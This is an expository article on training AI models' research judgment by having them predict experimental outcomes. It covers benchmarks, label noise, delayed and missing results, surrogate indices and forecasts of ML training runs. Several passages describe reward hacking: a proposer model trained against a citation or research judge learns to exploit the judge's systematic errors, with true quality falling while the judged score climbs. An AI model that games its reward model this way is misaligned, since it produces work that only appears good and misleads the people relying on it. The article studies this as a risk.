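# Training research taste by predicting outcomes

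## What research taste is and what it means to train it on outcomes

Research taste is the ability to pick problems worth solving, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. It has become a topic in machine learning because AI models now do much of the other work in research. According to Kanke's *rTaste* (2026), the leading AI companies report that agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) write much of their code and support a fast-growing number of experiments. People still make most of the decisions about what to work on. Kanke cites a risk assessment by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that found no evidence that any of four frontier companies relied on their internal agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

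One proposal for giving models this judgment is to have them predict how research turns out. In outcome prediction, a model reads about an experiment, or about two competing ideas, and states the result it expects before seeing the actual result, which is called the ground truth. Comparing the prediction with the ground truth gives a score, which can be used to measure the model's judgment or to train it. Part of the appeal is that this method doesn't require a definition of good taste, which nobody knows how to write. However, research results often come late, some are wrong, and some questions never get a result.

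### What the term covers

The three-part definition follows *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark that covers experiment design and interpretation but not the choice of problem. Jaffe and Sherburn distinguish taste from implementation, which means writing code, debugging it and running experiments.

Good implementation does not help researchers decide which question to study, what to vary in an experiment, or whether a result is real. Suppose a group wants to know why a language model cites papers that do not exist. It first has to decide that this question deserves the next six months and that the model's arithmetic errors do not. It then has to design experiments that can separate the possible causes, because a run that changes both the training data and the prompt cannot show which of them mattered. And if the rate of invented references drops from 12 to 11 percent in a single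 run, the group has to judge whether that is an effect or luck.

TastyBench, an early attempt to measure taste in language models, divides it more simply into strategic and tactical taste. Strategic taste is knowing which problems to choose. Tactical taste is knowing how to pursue them, which includes designing experiments and most of the work of interpreting them, since each result determines the next step. Much of what follows depends on this distinction, because the outcomes of tactical decisions tend to be known quickly, while those of strategic decisions take longer.

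Other authors define research taste differently. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) include the choice of what to read. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) think taste matters most when a researcher must commit to a direction before there is a verifiable objective. LessWrong's *Research Taste* page describes it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) describe it as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, which they define as the sum of a paper's expected citations over all future years.

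By the standard of Tong and colleagues, someone who is very good at spotting the next fashion has excellent taste. That person may have no taste in Kanke's sense, which is the ability to judge which experiments are worth running before their outcomes are known. What it means to report that a model has or lacks taste therefore depends on what the model's answers were scored against.

### Why people learn it slowly

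Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher (one who studies what goes on inside neural networks), compares acquiring research taste to training a network on very little data. A network's guesses are poor at first, and it needs many varied examples before they become useful. A researcher's examples are the few past decisions whose consequences have become visible. Experiments often produce results within hours or days, but it can take months to find out whether a research idea was good.

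After a decade, a researcher who finishes two projects a year has only twenty outcomes from which to judge their choice of problems, and luck or poor execution will have made many of those hard to interpret. If they run one experiment per working day, they have seen about 2,500 experimental results in the same period. Skill at choosing problems is therefore unlikely to grow as fast as tactical skill, and in Nanda's account tactical skill does develop first.

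Nanda recommends some ways around the shortage, including two exercises that amount to practicing outcome prediction. A student can get answers from a mentor long before results come in, and learns more by guessing the mentor's answer before asking. Reading papers also helps if the student predicts the results before reading them, although papers are a biased sample because failures are seldom published.

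Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, start from the same observation about people and bet that language models can learn faster, because a model can take in far more papers and results than any person. In an earlier study whose data they reuse, expert researchers needed 103.4 hours on average to carry out a single idea, so a researcher working 2,000 hours a year could finish about nineteen. Wen and colleagues collected 6,000 pairs of ideas with known winners from the existing literature for training alone. Each pair contains less information than a researcher gets from trying an idea, because someone who has watched an idea fail for three months usually knows something about why it failed, while a label such as "method B won" gives only the result.

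### From a finished paper to a prediction question

Wen and colleagues turn a published paper into a question with an answer. For example, a paper might propose a new jailbreaking method (a way of getting a chatbot to drop its safety rules) and compare it with an older method on several benchmarks (standard tests with a numerical score). A language model reads the paper and extracts the goal, the competing methods and the numbers in the results tables. It then summarizes each method, with instructions to leave out every empirical result. Authors often describe the older method briefly and not always fairly, so its summary draws on the paper that first proposed it.

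The winner is the method that did better on most of the benchmarks. Wen and colleagues drop ties and any pair with fewer than three benchmarks. They pair methods only within the same paper, because settings that affect the scores may differ between papers. Human annotators then check the test questions against the original papers. The most common mistake they found was confusion over whether a higher or lower score is better. Perplexity, for instance, measures how badly a model predicts text, so treating a higher score as better reverses the answer.

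The finished question gives the goal and the two summaries and asks which method wins on more benchmarks. A program can check the reply against the label instantly. Language models can change their answer when the two options swap places, so Wen and colleagues ask each question in both orders and count an answer as right only if it is right both times. Under this scoring, a model that guesses at random each time gets 25 percent on average, while a model that picks the same method in both orders gets 50 percent if its picks are unrelated to the correct answer.

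This tests prediction only if the model has not already read the answer. Every language model has a knowledge cut-off, the date after which it has seen no training data. Wen and colleagues mainly used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which has a cut-off of June 1, 2024. Every test question includes at least one method from after that date, while the training questions come from before it. A test in which the model predicts past research as though the result were still unknown is called a backtest, a term from finance, where traders try a strategy on old prices.

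The main danger in a backtest is leakage, where information that reveals the answer reaches the model. The most obvious source is training data. A search tool can also leak the answer, so Wen and colleagues let theirs retrieve only papers from before the cut-off date. The wording of the question can leak it too, and this is probably the hardest leak to prevent, because a summary's tone can reveal the winner even if the summary contains no numbers.

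Dates can settle some disputes about leakage. One commenter on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a forum post about predicting safety papers, objected to a figure that listed Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorised a paper from December 2025, two months after the model's release. But dates protect a backtest only until newer models are trained on data from the test period. Ai2, an AI research institute, built a dataset of roughly 100,000 papers in which models may use work from October 2023 to October 2024 and must forecast the following year. Ai2 sees no risk of contamination, because much of the data is newer than the training cut-offs of frontier models. That holds for the models of the time, but a model with a 2026 cut-off could have been trained on the whole test period. Zhong and colleagues ended their literature at the close of 2025 and compared models' proposals with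 papers from 2026, but only two of their six models had finished training before 2026.

Predicting results that do not exist yet prevents answers from leaking. In Kanke's study, each model proposes five small experiments based on a recent paper. For each experiment, it states in advance what would count as a positive result and estimates the probability of getting one. It then ranks the five, and a separate agent attempts all of them regardless of rank. Each experiment costs money to run, so a few hundred questions make a large study, whereas a backtest can draw thousands from published papers.

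### Testing, training a judge, rewarding ideas

The simplest use of outcome prediction is to test a model without training it, by counting how often its predictions are right. This count is an incomplete measure of taste, because a model can predict results well without being good at choosing experiments. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on experimentation, describes taste as a feel for which activities will be informative, and an experiment is not informative if everybody can foresee its result. If an experiment can only succeed or fail, and success has probability p, the result carries −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits of information on average. That is one bit at p = 0.5 and 0.29 bits at p = 0.95. Outcome prediction supplies the estimate of p, so a researcher who predicts poorly will waste runs on experiments with foreseeable results. But this calculation doesn't measure whether the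 question matters, since the result of a fair coin toss also carries one bit.

The same questions can also train a judge, a model that picks the better of two ideas. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples with correct answers so that it becomes more likely to produce those answers. Wen and colleagues did this with their 6,000 pairs. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the method to much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, and takes the winners from public leaderboards.

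The other way is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several attempts at a question, including its reasoning, an automatic check marks each one, and training makes the attempts that passed more likely. Developers use it heavily for mathematics and programming, where a known answer or a test program can provide the check. Past outcomes make it usable for research judgment by supplying questions with right answers. Tong and colleagues trained a judge this way on pairs of papers from the same field and period, with the more cited paper as the right answer. Each attempt scores 1 if it picks that paper and 0 if not. The training signal is the number of standard deviations by which that score is above or below the average for all attempts at the same pair. If two attempts out of eight are right, those two get about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. If all eight agree,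 the signal is zero and the model learns nothing from that pair.

A judge can be used to train a model that proposes research. A model whose scores serve as the reward for training another model is called a reward model. Chatbot developers were already using reward models. They collect people's preferences between answers, train a reward model to imitate those preferences, and then train the chatbot to score well with it. Tong and colleagues use their citation judge as the reward model. The proposing model reads a paper and writes a group of follow-up ideas. The judge compares every idea with every other, and an idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so one that beats five of its seven rivals gets a reward of 5/7.

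At this last stage, nobody carries out the ideas, so the judge's opinion is the only training signal. The judge's errors therefore do more harm than they would in a test. A judge that overrates mathematical complexity loses a few points on a benchmark, but as a reward model it will train the proposer to write mathematically complex ideas, and the proposer will get better at this for as long as training continues. A more cautious approach is to have the judge rank candidate experiments and have agents run the top few, so that the results can correct the judge. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tries this with a fixed budget of experiments.

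### Answer keys by delay

All three uses need results, and some results take much longer than others. Delayed ground truth is a result that arrives well after the judgment it settles, with a delay of anywhere from a few hours to decades. The delays below are rough estimates.

| Answer key | Usual delay | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Validation score (performance on data held back from training) | Minutes to days | Whether the problem was worth working on |
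| Finished project | Days to months | Whether a better team would have made the idea work |
| Published comparison of methods | Months to a year or two | How the ideas that nobody published would have done |
| Replication by another group | Years | Whether a real effect is also an important one |
| Citations | Years | Whether attention followed quality |
| Later expert verdict | Years to decades | Whether the experts are right, and how much is hindsight |
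| None | – | Everything except what people think now |

The trend down the table is a problem for anyone who wants to train strategic taste, because the quick keys mostly grade tactical decisions. The slow ones come closer to measuring whether a line of research justified the years spent on it, but they rely on proxy labels, which are measurable stand-ins for what one cares about. Citations are the standard example. Trehan and Chopra cite older work on the science of science which found that citation counts reflect author visibility, journal prestige and network effects more than research quality.

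A backtest avoids the wait for outcomes only for past choices. We can already count a 2015 paper's citations, and a model can learn from them in seconds, but they show how choices made in 2015 turned out. Citations for this year's choices will still take years to accumulate. Trehan and Chopra add that when a signal takes years to form, it is hard to control for time and to keep the answers out of the training data.

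### Why alignment researchers are interested

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. According to *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, the main plan of many AI companies is to automate research on AI safety. The essay also summarises a "garbage-in, garbage-out" worry about that plan. People want AI's help making powerful AI safe because they do not know how to do it themselves, so a model that learns the work from them will learn their mistakes.

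Outcome prediction looks like a partial solution, since the answer comes from an experiment rather than the opinion of whoever set the question. How much it helps depends on the kind of alignment research. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is most optimistic about work that people can evaluate through empirical feedback or formal methods, and proposes using plenty of it to help automate the rest safely. The rest is hard-to-verify research, such as an argument about how a system much smarter than its overseers would behave. No experiment, proof or metric settles its quality within a useful time, so there is no outcome to train on. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had to use experienced researchers' preferences as the answer key in *TASTE*, which tests models' judgment of AI safety proposals. A judge trained on outcomes would be useful for such questions only if what it learned from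 research that can be verified also applied to them.

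## How much a late and noisy result can teach

Errors, delays and gaps in the record of research outcomes limit how much a model can learn from it. Statisticians and economists faced these problems long before anyone trained a language model on research papers, and some of them quantified the effects.

### Wrong answers in the key

Take questions that ask which of two methods did better, and suppose that a share e of the recorded winners are wrong. This share is the label noise. A predictor with true accuracy a scores a point in two situations: it picks the real winner and the record is correct, or it picks the real loser and the record is wrong. Adding the two gives

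measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) gives the general form of this formula, for labels that flip at random with a fixed probability, and traces the problem to Angluin and Laird (1988).

If the answer key is wrong on a random 20 percent of yes-or-no questions (e = 0.2), a perfect predictor scores 80 percent, one that is right 75 percent of the time scores 65, and a guesser still scores 50. The better predictor stays ahead on average, but skill is harder to detect because the 75 percent predictor's lead over chance falls from 25 points to 15. The number of questions needed to tell a lead from luck grows with the inverse square of the lead, so the noisy key requires (25/15)², or about 2.8, times as many. The lead reaches two standard errors (a common threshold for taking a difference seriously) after 16 questions with a clean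 key and about 44 with the noisy one.

The formula assumes that errors in the key are independent of the predictor's errors, which is doubtful for research papers. Suppose authors tune their new method for weeks and the older one for an afternoon, and as a result a fifth of papers report the wrong winner, nearly always the newer method. A model trained on these papers can learn to favor new methods too much, and this bias will raise its score on a test made from similar papers. In the extreme case, the model scores 100 percent on the test but is right only 80 percent of the time.

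Wen and colleagues lowered e in two ways. First, they took a majority over benchmarks, so that errors partly cancel. If each benchmark gave the wrong winner 20 percent of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three would be wrong about 10 percent of the time. The real gain is smaller because benchmarks in one paper share the same tuning. Second, annotators' checks reduced the share of wrong labels from 11 to 2.5 percent over four rounds, though that figure only covers mistakes in copying results out of papers. Testing whether a second run would produce the same winner requires doing the second run, as Jaffe and Sherburn did to estimate their noise floor, the error that even a perfect predictor would make.

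Training can tolerate a moderate rate of wrong labels. In reinforcement learning on two-way questions, a wrong label reverses the reward of every attempt at that question, so attempts that picked the real winner get 0 and the others get 1. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested this kind of error by training an 8-billion-parameter model to write short programs and, with probability p, inverting all the test results for a group of attempts. On average this multiplies the training signal by 1 − 2p, so the signal still favors correct programs as long as p is below one half. At the error rates they tried up to 20 percent, the model finished within about one point of a model trained on correct results, although their confidence intervals allow for losses of three or four points. Performance dropped substantially at 40 percent.

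*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the threshold mathematically. The outcome depends on J, the rate at which a checker accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If J is above zero, noise slows learning but does not change where it ends. At zero the model drifts, and below zero it gets steadily worse. If labels flip with the same probability e in both directions, J equals 1 − 2e, which is 0.6 in the example above.

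Research records are probably harder to learn from than this implies. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model saw a problem. In a dataset of published papers, a wrong result stays wrong, and a model that sees it several times can memorize it. Errors in research records may also follow a pattern. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the program tests with a small language model that predicted whether each test would pass, the best score fell from 0.90 to 0.70. The small model may have been wrong more often, but a model can also learn to exploit systematic errors.

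### How many pairs a test needs

Even with a perfect answer key, a short test measures skill poorly. The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the expected score and n is the number of independent pairs.

| Test | Pairs | Standard error at 50% | Range that holds 95% of guessers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, comparison with human experts | 45 | 7.5 points | 35–65% |
| Baig and colleagues, safety proposals | 92 | 5.2 points | 40–60% |
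| Wen and colleagues, full test | 1,585 | 1.3 points | 47.5–52.5% |

On 45 pairs, a gap of 15 points between two predictors is about seven questions. The predictor from the earlier example, with a true accuracy of 75 percent and a noisy key, would score 65 percent on average, which is at the edge of the guessers' range, so a 45-pair test would fail to detect its skill about half the time. If twenty models with no skill take any of these tests, about one of them should score outside the range by luck.

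These standard errors are too small if the pairs overlap. Baig and colleagues built their 92 pairs from only 50 proposals, and they capped each proposal at ten pairs because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166. A model that badly misjudges a single proposal can still get ten questions wrong. Counting the same pair twice also makes the standard error too small. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, presents each pair in both orders but counts it as one observation. If Baig and colleagues counted both orders separately, they would have 184 answers and an apparent standard error of 3.7 points, with no added information.

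More pairs are easy to get from published papers, but getting them any other way takes a lot of work. Wen and colleagues also have 33 pairs based on unpublished ideas, which give a standard error of 8.7 points. Halving that error would take four times as many ideas, or roughly 14,000 hours of work at about 103 hours per idea.

### Asking in both orders

Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals moved models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Order-swapped scoring, which requires a right answer in both orders, removes the benefit of favoring a position but makes the score harder to interpret. It helps to write the score as c × k, where c is the share of pairs on which the model picks the same option both times and k is the share of those picks that are right.

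Independent coin flips score 25 percent, because c and k are both 0.5. A guesser who guesses once and keeps that answer has c = 1 and scores 50 percent. A model that always picks the option listed first has c = 0 and scores zero. Chance performance can therefore fall anywhere from 0 to 50 percent, so a score below 50 does not show that a model's judgment is worse than guessing.

GPT-4.1 scored about 52 percent on Wen and colleagues' test before fine-tuning, and they describe such models as no better than random guessing. That is correct if, for nearly every pair, the model chose the same answer whichever order the options were shown in. But inconsistent pairs earn nothing on this test, so if the model was consistent on only 80 percent of pairs, it was right on 65 percent of those, which is some skill. Baig and colleagues instead average over the two orders, so an inconsistent pair earns half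 a point and any guesser scores 50 percent on average. With 80 percent consistency, GPT-4.1 would have scored 62 percent by their method.

### Two costs of delay

A backtest avoids the wait, but what a model learns from old decisions may be out of date. A trick for getting weak language models to reason could have won every comparison in its year but be useless now on models that reason well without it. This problem is worse when outcomes are slow, because if it takes ten years to see whether a research direction succeeded, the newest usable examples are ten years old.

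There is no such shortcut when learning from one's own new choices. Five years, or 43,800 hours, allow 4,380 rounds of feedback at ten hours each, but only two complete rounds at two years each. Running projects in parallel produces more results per round without adding rounds. Jaffe and Sherburn draw a similar distinction between a longer run and a bigger cluster of chips. A lab running a thousand two-year projects at a time will have 2,000 results after five years, but only two opportunities to revise its choices in light of them. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) contrasts mathematics, where a program can generate and check huge numbers of candidates at almost no expense, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative.

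*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) studies a learner that has to keep choosing while earlier results are still outstanding. It measures performance by regret, the total reward the learner misses compared with making the best single choice every time. How much delay adds to regret depends on the largest number of results outstanding at any moment.

If each option has a fixed success rate, delay adds a limited amount to the regret, meaning the successes lost by choosing worse options. Suppose a funder starts one project a month in one of two fields, where 30 and 20 percent of projects succeed, and results take two years. At most 24 results are pending at any time, and each project in the worse field yields 0.1 fewer successes on average, so the proven limit on the extra regret is 2.4 successes, however long the funder continues. Intuitively, a late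 result is as informative as a prompt one, so delay harms only the choices made before the result arrives.

If success rates can change in any way, delay multiplies the regret instead. Joulani and colleagues analyze a method for this case that runs several copies of a learner and gives each copy a new decision only after its previous result has come in. A 24-month delay requires 25 copies, each learning from one decision in 25. If the learner's regret limit grows with the square root of the number of decisions, the limit becomes √25, or five, times as high. These are all upper limits, and Joulani and colleagues had no proof that the losses are unavoidable, except when the learner also sees the results its rejected options would have produced.

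Research fits the milder case only in part. The funder chose between the same two fields repeatedly, but most research ideas are new, so a learner has to generalize from similar ones. The theorem for fixed success rates also assumes that delay is unrelated to outcome. In research, a failing project often ends after three months while a successful one takes three years, so the earliest results understate the success rate. Finally, in the theory, the loss from delay depends on how many decisions are made during the wait, not on how many years it lasts. A system that makes a choice every ten hours and waits two years for results has 1,752 choices still awaiting results, and the limit in the two-field example rises from 2.4 lost successes to about 175. Making AI systems decide faster does not reduce this loss unless the results also come faster.

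### Early signs of a late outcome

Economists who cannot wait for a late outcome often predict it from early ones. The best-known method is the surrogate index of Susan Athey and colleagues. They fit a model that predicts the final outcome from early indicators, using historical data that contains both. In a new experiment, they measure only the early indicators and use the model's prediction in place of the final outcome. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on industry practice, mentions that companies also use a cruder version, in which they take the short-run effect on a metric, perhaps multiply it by a conversion factor, and treat the result as the long-run effect.

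Early data can substitute well for a late result once someone has learned how to weight it. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares a surrogate index, which combines early data to predict long-term revenue, with the revenue that customers had actually brought in after 18 months. From the second month on, the index gave estimates of a treatment's effect that were indistinguishable from those based on the real 18-month figure. Choosing treatments to maximize revenue in the first six months did not detectably beat what the company was already doing.

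One could take research directions that began ten or fifteen years ago and record what was visible after six months, such as whether another group had reproduced the first result and how many outsiders were using the method. A model fitted to predict the ten-year outcomes from these records could then score new directions at six months. If the assumptions hold, this would shorten the wait for feedback from ten years to six months.

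*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions. The first is that the new experiment is a fair comparison, with no hidden differences between the groups. The second, surrogacy, is that once we know a project's early indicators and background, knowing which treatment it received doesn't help predict its final outcome. The third, comparability, is that the relationship between early indicators and final outcomes is the same in the old data and the new.

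Surrogacy is the least plausible assumption for research. A publicity campaign can bring a method many early users without making it more useful, and a theory that nobody used in its first year can matter enormously by its eighth. Adding indicators makes the assumption more plausible, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains, but a hidden common cause can still make them misleading. If famous teams attract both early users and long-term funding, for example, early use will look like a better sign of quality than it is. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, a change improves the early indicator but harms the final outcome. Comparability is also harder to assume now. A follow-up paper took months of work ten years ago, but an AI agent can now write one in days, so the same number of follow-ups is weaker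 evidence of a paper's value.

### Results that never arrive

Some outcomes are missing because of an earlier decision. The standard example is bail, which *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) uses to introduce the problem. We learn whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge releases them. Lakkaraju and colleagues formulated the modern version of the problem in 2017 and called it selective labels. A closely related problem in medicine has an older name, verification bias. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), it arises when doctors establish the true diagnosis only for patients they chose to send for the definitive test.

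Research records show outcomes only for the ideas that were tried. Suppose 100 ideas rely on an unfamiliar technique and 20 of them would work. A lab funds the ten with the best pilot results, and six succeed. The success rate is 60 percent among the funded ideas, but it would have been only 16 percent (14 of 90) among those the lab turned down. If the lab then leaves three of its four failures unpublished, outsiders see six successes in seven attempts. A model trained on the published record will overrate the technique because the descriptions it reads do not mention the pilots, and a test made from the same record will not expose the mistake.

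Gaps in the record are easier to fill where experts disagree, because one lab will have tried the sort of idea that another rejected. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) looks at cases where experts all agree. If everybody rejects a certain kind of case, the data contain no examples of it, and a model can only extrapolate from other kinds. This matters for research taste because good ideas that everyone dismisses are the ones we would most like a model to find. The direct remedy is to try some rejected ideas anyway, preferably chosen at random. Kanke's design does this on a small scale, since an agent attempts all five of a model's proposed experiments whatever their rank, but the model still chooses which five to propose.

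### Bad idea, bad execution or bad luck

When an idea does get a result, the result also depends on who carried out the idea and what happened along the way. Credit assignment means working out how much each decision contributed to the outcome.

Suppose idea A works 60 percent of the time when a team executes it well, and idea B works 40 percent of the time. Two teams try one idea each, and if exactly one succeeds, its idea is recorded as the winner. With perfect execution, A wins alone with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and B with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so luck alone makes 31 percent of the recorded winners wrong. If each team also has an even chance of botching the work, the success rates fall to 30 and 20 percent, and 37 percent of the recorded winners are wrong. By the formula for label noise, a test that uses these winners as its answer key needs about 14 times as many pairs as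 a test with an error-free key.

The usual answer is to compare choices made under the same conditions. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this with records of AI agents working on software and machine-learning tasks. When several attempts at one task start the same way and then diverge, the later results show which direction was better. They also use single attempts in which the agent abandoned one direction and succeeded with another. The evaluated model sees the record up to the fork and has to choose a direction. Work done after the fork can also affect the result, so Pan and colleagues discard forks where the outcome does not clearly follow from the choice or the wording reveals the answer. They kept 502 of 4,657 candidate forks.

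They then sorted the forks by how late the deciding evidence appears. Under order-swapped scoring, 14 models averaged 62.3 percent when a decisive fact was visible before the fork, and 21.0 percent when it took a completed check or more substantial later work to justify the better choice. Coin flips would get 25 percent. Two models gained at most about two points from more reasoning, measured between the lowest and highest settings. Part of the drop may be noise, since execution and luck have more room to affect a later result. These are also agent runs on bounded tasks, while the slow outcomes in research take years.

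### Training a model to please the judge

A judge can do well on every test described so far and still fail as a reward model, because the tests use ideas that people ordinarily have, while training pushes a model toward whatever scores highest.

In the simplest version of the problem, the judge makes only random errors. Suppose its score is an idea's true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, both normally distributed. Such a judge picks the better of two random ideas 75 percent of the time. If a model writes 1,000 ideas and keeps the top-scoring one, that idea's score will be about 4.6 standard deviations of true quality above average, but its true quality will be only about 2.3 above. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule that the real share of an apparent gain is Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).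 The overstatement is harmless here, because more selection still produces better ideas.

Their experiments went worse than that. They let a large reward model play the part of the truth, trained smaller ones to imitate its preferences, and then optimized a language model against the imitations. True quality rose at first and then fell, while the imitation's score kept climbing. For the method that writes n answers and keeps the top-scoring one, they fitted the curve

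true gain = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would normally write, and α and β depend on the judge. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. Independent noise with a bell-shaped distribution cannot produce a decline, so the optimized model must also have found answers that the judge overrates for some other reason, perhaps because it saw nothing like them in training.

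Judges improve with more outcomes, but with sharply diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues found that judges learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that beyond a certain amount of optimization, the best achievable gain grows only with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Raising M from 600 to 300,000, the range they tested, increases √(log M) by 40 percent. The pattern held when they made 33.6 percent of the labels wrong, although their method mostly flips labels between answers of similar quality, where an error does little harm.

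Research judges have had much less scrutiny in this role. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* proposes its predictor as a reward model for research agents, but acknowledges that it lacks sufficient experiments on using the predictor to generate ideas. Tong and colleagues trained a model against their citation judge and report that the model's ideas have higher judged impact than those of strong competitors. Gao and colleagues could see the decline because they could check against a source of truth at every stage. The equivalent for research ideas is to carry out a sample of the model's proposals at several points in training and see whether the results improve along with the scores.

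## Predicting training runs and logged experiments

Machine-learning experiments are the easiest place to test whether a model can learn research judgment from results. A run ends within minutes or days, and its result is logged automatically as a number. Anyone who doubts the number can repeat the run with a different random seed (the value that fixes the random choices in training) and see how much the result changes. Labs and open projects have kept such logs for years, so there are already many recorded results to score predictions against.

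### Choosing between two programs

An agent that does machine-learning work writes a program, runs it, looks at the score and writes another. On MLE-bench, a set of tasks from past data-science competitions, a single run can take nine hours. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model could pick the better of two programs without running either. They collected 895 programs that agents had written for 26 of the tasks and formed 18,438 pairs of programs for the same task. The right answer is the program with the better score on the competition's test data. The model receives the task, both programs and a short report on the data, which might include a warning that only 8.5 percent of the examples are positive.

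DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better of two programs 61.5 percent of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8 percent, while a rule that always picks the more complex program got 50.8 percent. When DeepSeek saw only the task and the code, its accuracy was 56.7 percent, and adding a report on the wrong data did not change that. So part of its skill is matching a method to the data, which is a modest form of tactical taste. The skill is also more limited than the pair score suggests, because when DeepSeek ranked five programs, it put the best one first 31 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

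Even an agent that runs its programs can't see the test data, so it compares them by their validation scores. Zheng and colleagues found that the program with the better validation score also had the better test score in only 72.2 percent of pairs, and they took this figure as a rough ceiling for prediction. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, exceeded this ceiling by fine-tuning a 9-billion-parameter model on 5,000 of the pairs, which raised its accuracy on 12,438 other pairs from 54.5 to 79.4 percent. The model could beat validation scores because it had learned from test results, which an agent never sees while it works.

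Some of that gain comes from familiarity, because the same program can appear in several pairs and the model may have memorized which programs are strong. On the 501 test pairs in which both programs were new to it, the trained model was right 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 48.1 percent for the same model before training. But all 26 tasks appeared in the training data, so even these pairs tested it only on new solutions to known problems. Lee and colleagues also tried 91 pairs of programs from another source. Their model got 70.3 percent right and a DeepSeek model without this training got 63.7 percent, but with so few pairs, the difference could be chance.

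Reasoning before answering changed an untrained model's accuracy by 0.3 points, while training a model of the same size added about 25. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that when a model reasons about two programs before anyone runs them, the reasoning can help it use the information in the programs and the task description but can't add to that information. Stronger models do seem to gain more from reasoning, since DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy rose from 55.9 to 61.3 percent in Zheng and colleagues' tests when it reasoned first.

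*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a hundred times as much data and a broader prediction target. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 497,056 logged runs to predict everything a program would print, including error messages and the final validation score. The model's prediction matched the real output for 77.9 percent of held-out programs, against 41.1 percent for the best model without this training. Much of this accuracy comes from predicting whether code will work. About 59 percent of the programs in the training data crashed or ran out of time, and the model did best on syntax errors, which can be found by reading the code carefully. Under Jaffe and Sherburn's distinction, predicting such failures is a matter of implementation rather than taste. The model's predicted validation score was within 5 percent of the true value in 78.1 percent of cases, but a baseline that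 always predicted a typical result for the task was that close in 55.2 percent.

Ko and colleagues also left three tasks out of training. On these, the trained model matched the real output 53.3 percent of the time, compared with 42.1 percent for an untrained DeepSeek model. Its lead was about 37 points on tasks it had trained on but only 11 on the new ones, so most of what it had learned was specific to the tasks in the log.

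### Predicting the effect of a change

Researchers usually choose among possible changes to a working recipe, and rarely between two finished programs. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* deals with this situation. A Research World Model is a model that takes a description of a research environment and a proposed change, and predicts the result before anyone runs the experiment. An environment is a reference recipe with its data, computing budget and metric. To check predictions against real results, the researchers recorded 2,653 experiments in nine environments. Six are for pretraining small language models (the first and longest stage of training), two are for later stages of training, and one is for making a finished model run faster. The experiments took 171,862 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 65 hours each. At the researchers' assumed price of $3 an hour, they cost roughly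 $516,000 in total.

The quantity to predict is the gain, which is the changed recipe's score minus the reference's, with the sign flipped for metrics where lower is better. A second run of the same change would give a slightly different gain, so the model aims for the middle of the possible results:

predicted gain ≈ median gain over repeated runs of the changed recipe

The metric in most of the pretraining environments is bits per byte, the number of bits a model uses to encode each byte of test text. If the reference uses 1.00 bits and the changed recipe uses 0.98, the gain is +0.02. Each record holds a single run, so predictions of the median are scored against a result that includes random variation.

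Claude Opus 5 made the predictions, once with and once without records of past experiments in its prompt. The table below gives the Spearman rank correlation between its predicted order of the changes and the measured order. The correlation is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For comparison, two simple statistical methods used the same records. Nearest-neighbor matching finds the most similar past changes and predicts their median gain, while ridge regression predicts the gain as a fitted weighted sum of a change's features.

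| Where the records came from | Opus 5 without records | Opus 5 with records | Nearest neighbor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same environment (average of five) | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Four other environments (average of five) | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

The rows use different test experiments, so only comparisons within a row are fair. Given records from the same environment, even the simple methods do better than Opus 5 does without any records, but they do much worse than it when their records come from elsewhere.

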